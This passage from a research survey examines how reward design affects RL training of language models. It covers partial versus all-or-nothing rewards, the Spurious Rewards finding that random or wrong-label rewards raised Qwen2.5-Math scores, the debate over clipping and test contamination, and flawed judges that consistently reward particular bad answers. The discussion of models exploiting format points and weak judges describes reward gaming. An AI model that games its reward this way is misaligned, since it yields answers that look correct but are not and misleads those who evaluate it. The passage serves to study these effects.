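They tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two writing instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the model's initial probability of following each instruction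 doesn't reliably predict which reward will work better.

Adding format points to an answer reward gives partial credit of this kind, and the mediocre output it rewards is a wrong answer in the correct format. This fits the finding in FrameThinker, by He and colleagues, that format points led the model to act less and less.

### Why random rewards sometimes work

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly poor rewards, including one that contains no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a text model that scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark before this training.

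| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority vote | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of a point | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

The wrong labels were answers the model had favored. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of them are close to the correct answer, and that matching one still requires a readable answer. Neither explanation applies to random rewards.

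Their main explanation is a habit the model had before training. It wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. Two experiments support this explanation. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. When responses containing "python" earned no reward, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped. Rewarding answers that matched wrong labels still helped then, so the code habit doesn't fully explain the gains.

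Rewarding the word "python" improved this model but ruined the arithmetic models of Egashira and colleagues. The conditional advantage explains both results, because code accompanied right answers in this model and invented outputs in theirs.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain how random rewards can favor a habit even though the average advantage is zero for every response. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96 before clipping takes effect, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, accuracy no longer improved reliably but rose or fell by chance from run to run.

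Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive a limit on the size of the clipping effect and argue that clipping gives no useful learning signal. They say it makes the model more certain, but certainty alone doesn't make the model more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

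Memorized test questions are another possible cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to test data that leaked into the model's earlier training, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to changes inside the model that activate memorized answers. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME competition, which was written after the models' training data ended, are consistent with this. Rewards not based on right answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewarding right answers worked clearly better.

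The findings on random rewards and on GLM-V's weak check conflict less than they seem to. A random reward has no pattern to exploit, so it can at most amplify the model's existing behavior, while a flawed judge consistently rewards particular bad answers.

These experiments used text models, but many vision-language experiments also start from Qwen models. In the blank-image experiment by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, even a reward for format alone slightly raised a Qwen model's average. New rewards in this literature often produce gains of one or two points. Training the same model on the same questions with random rewards would show how much of such a gain depends on what the reward measures.
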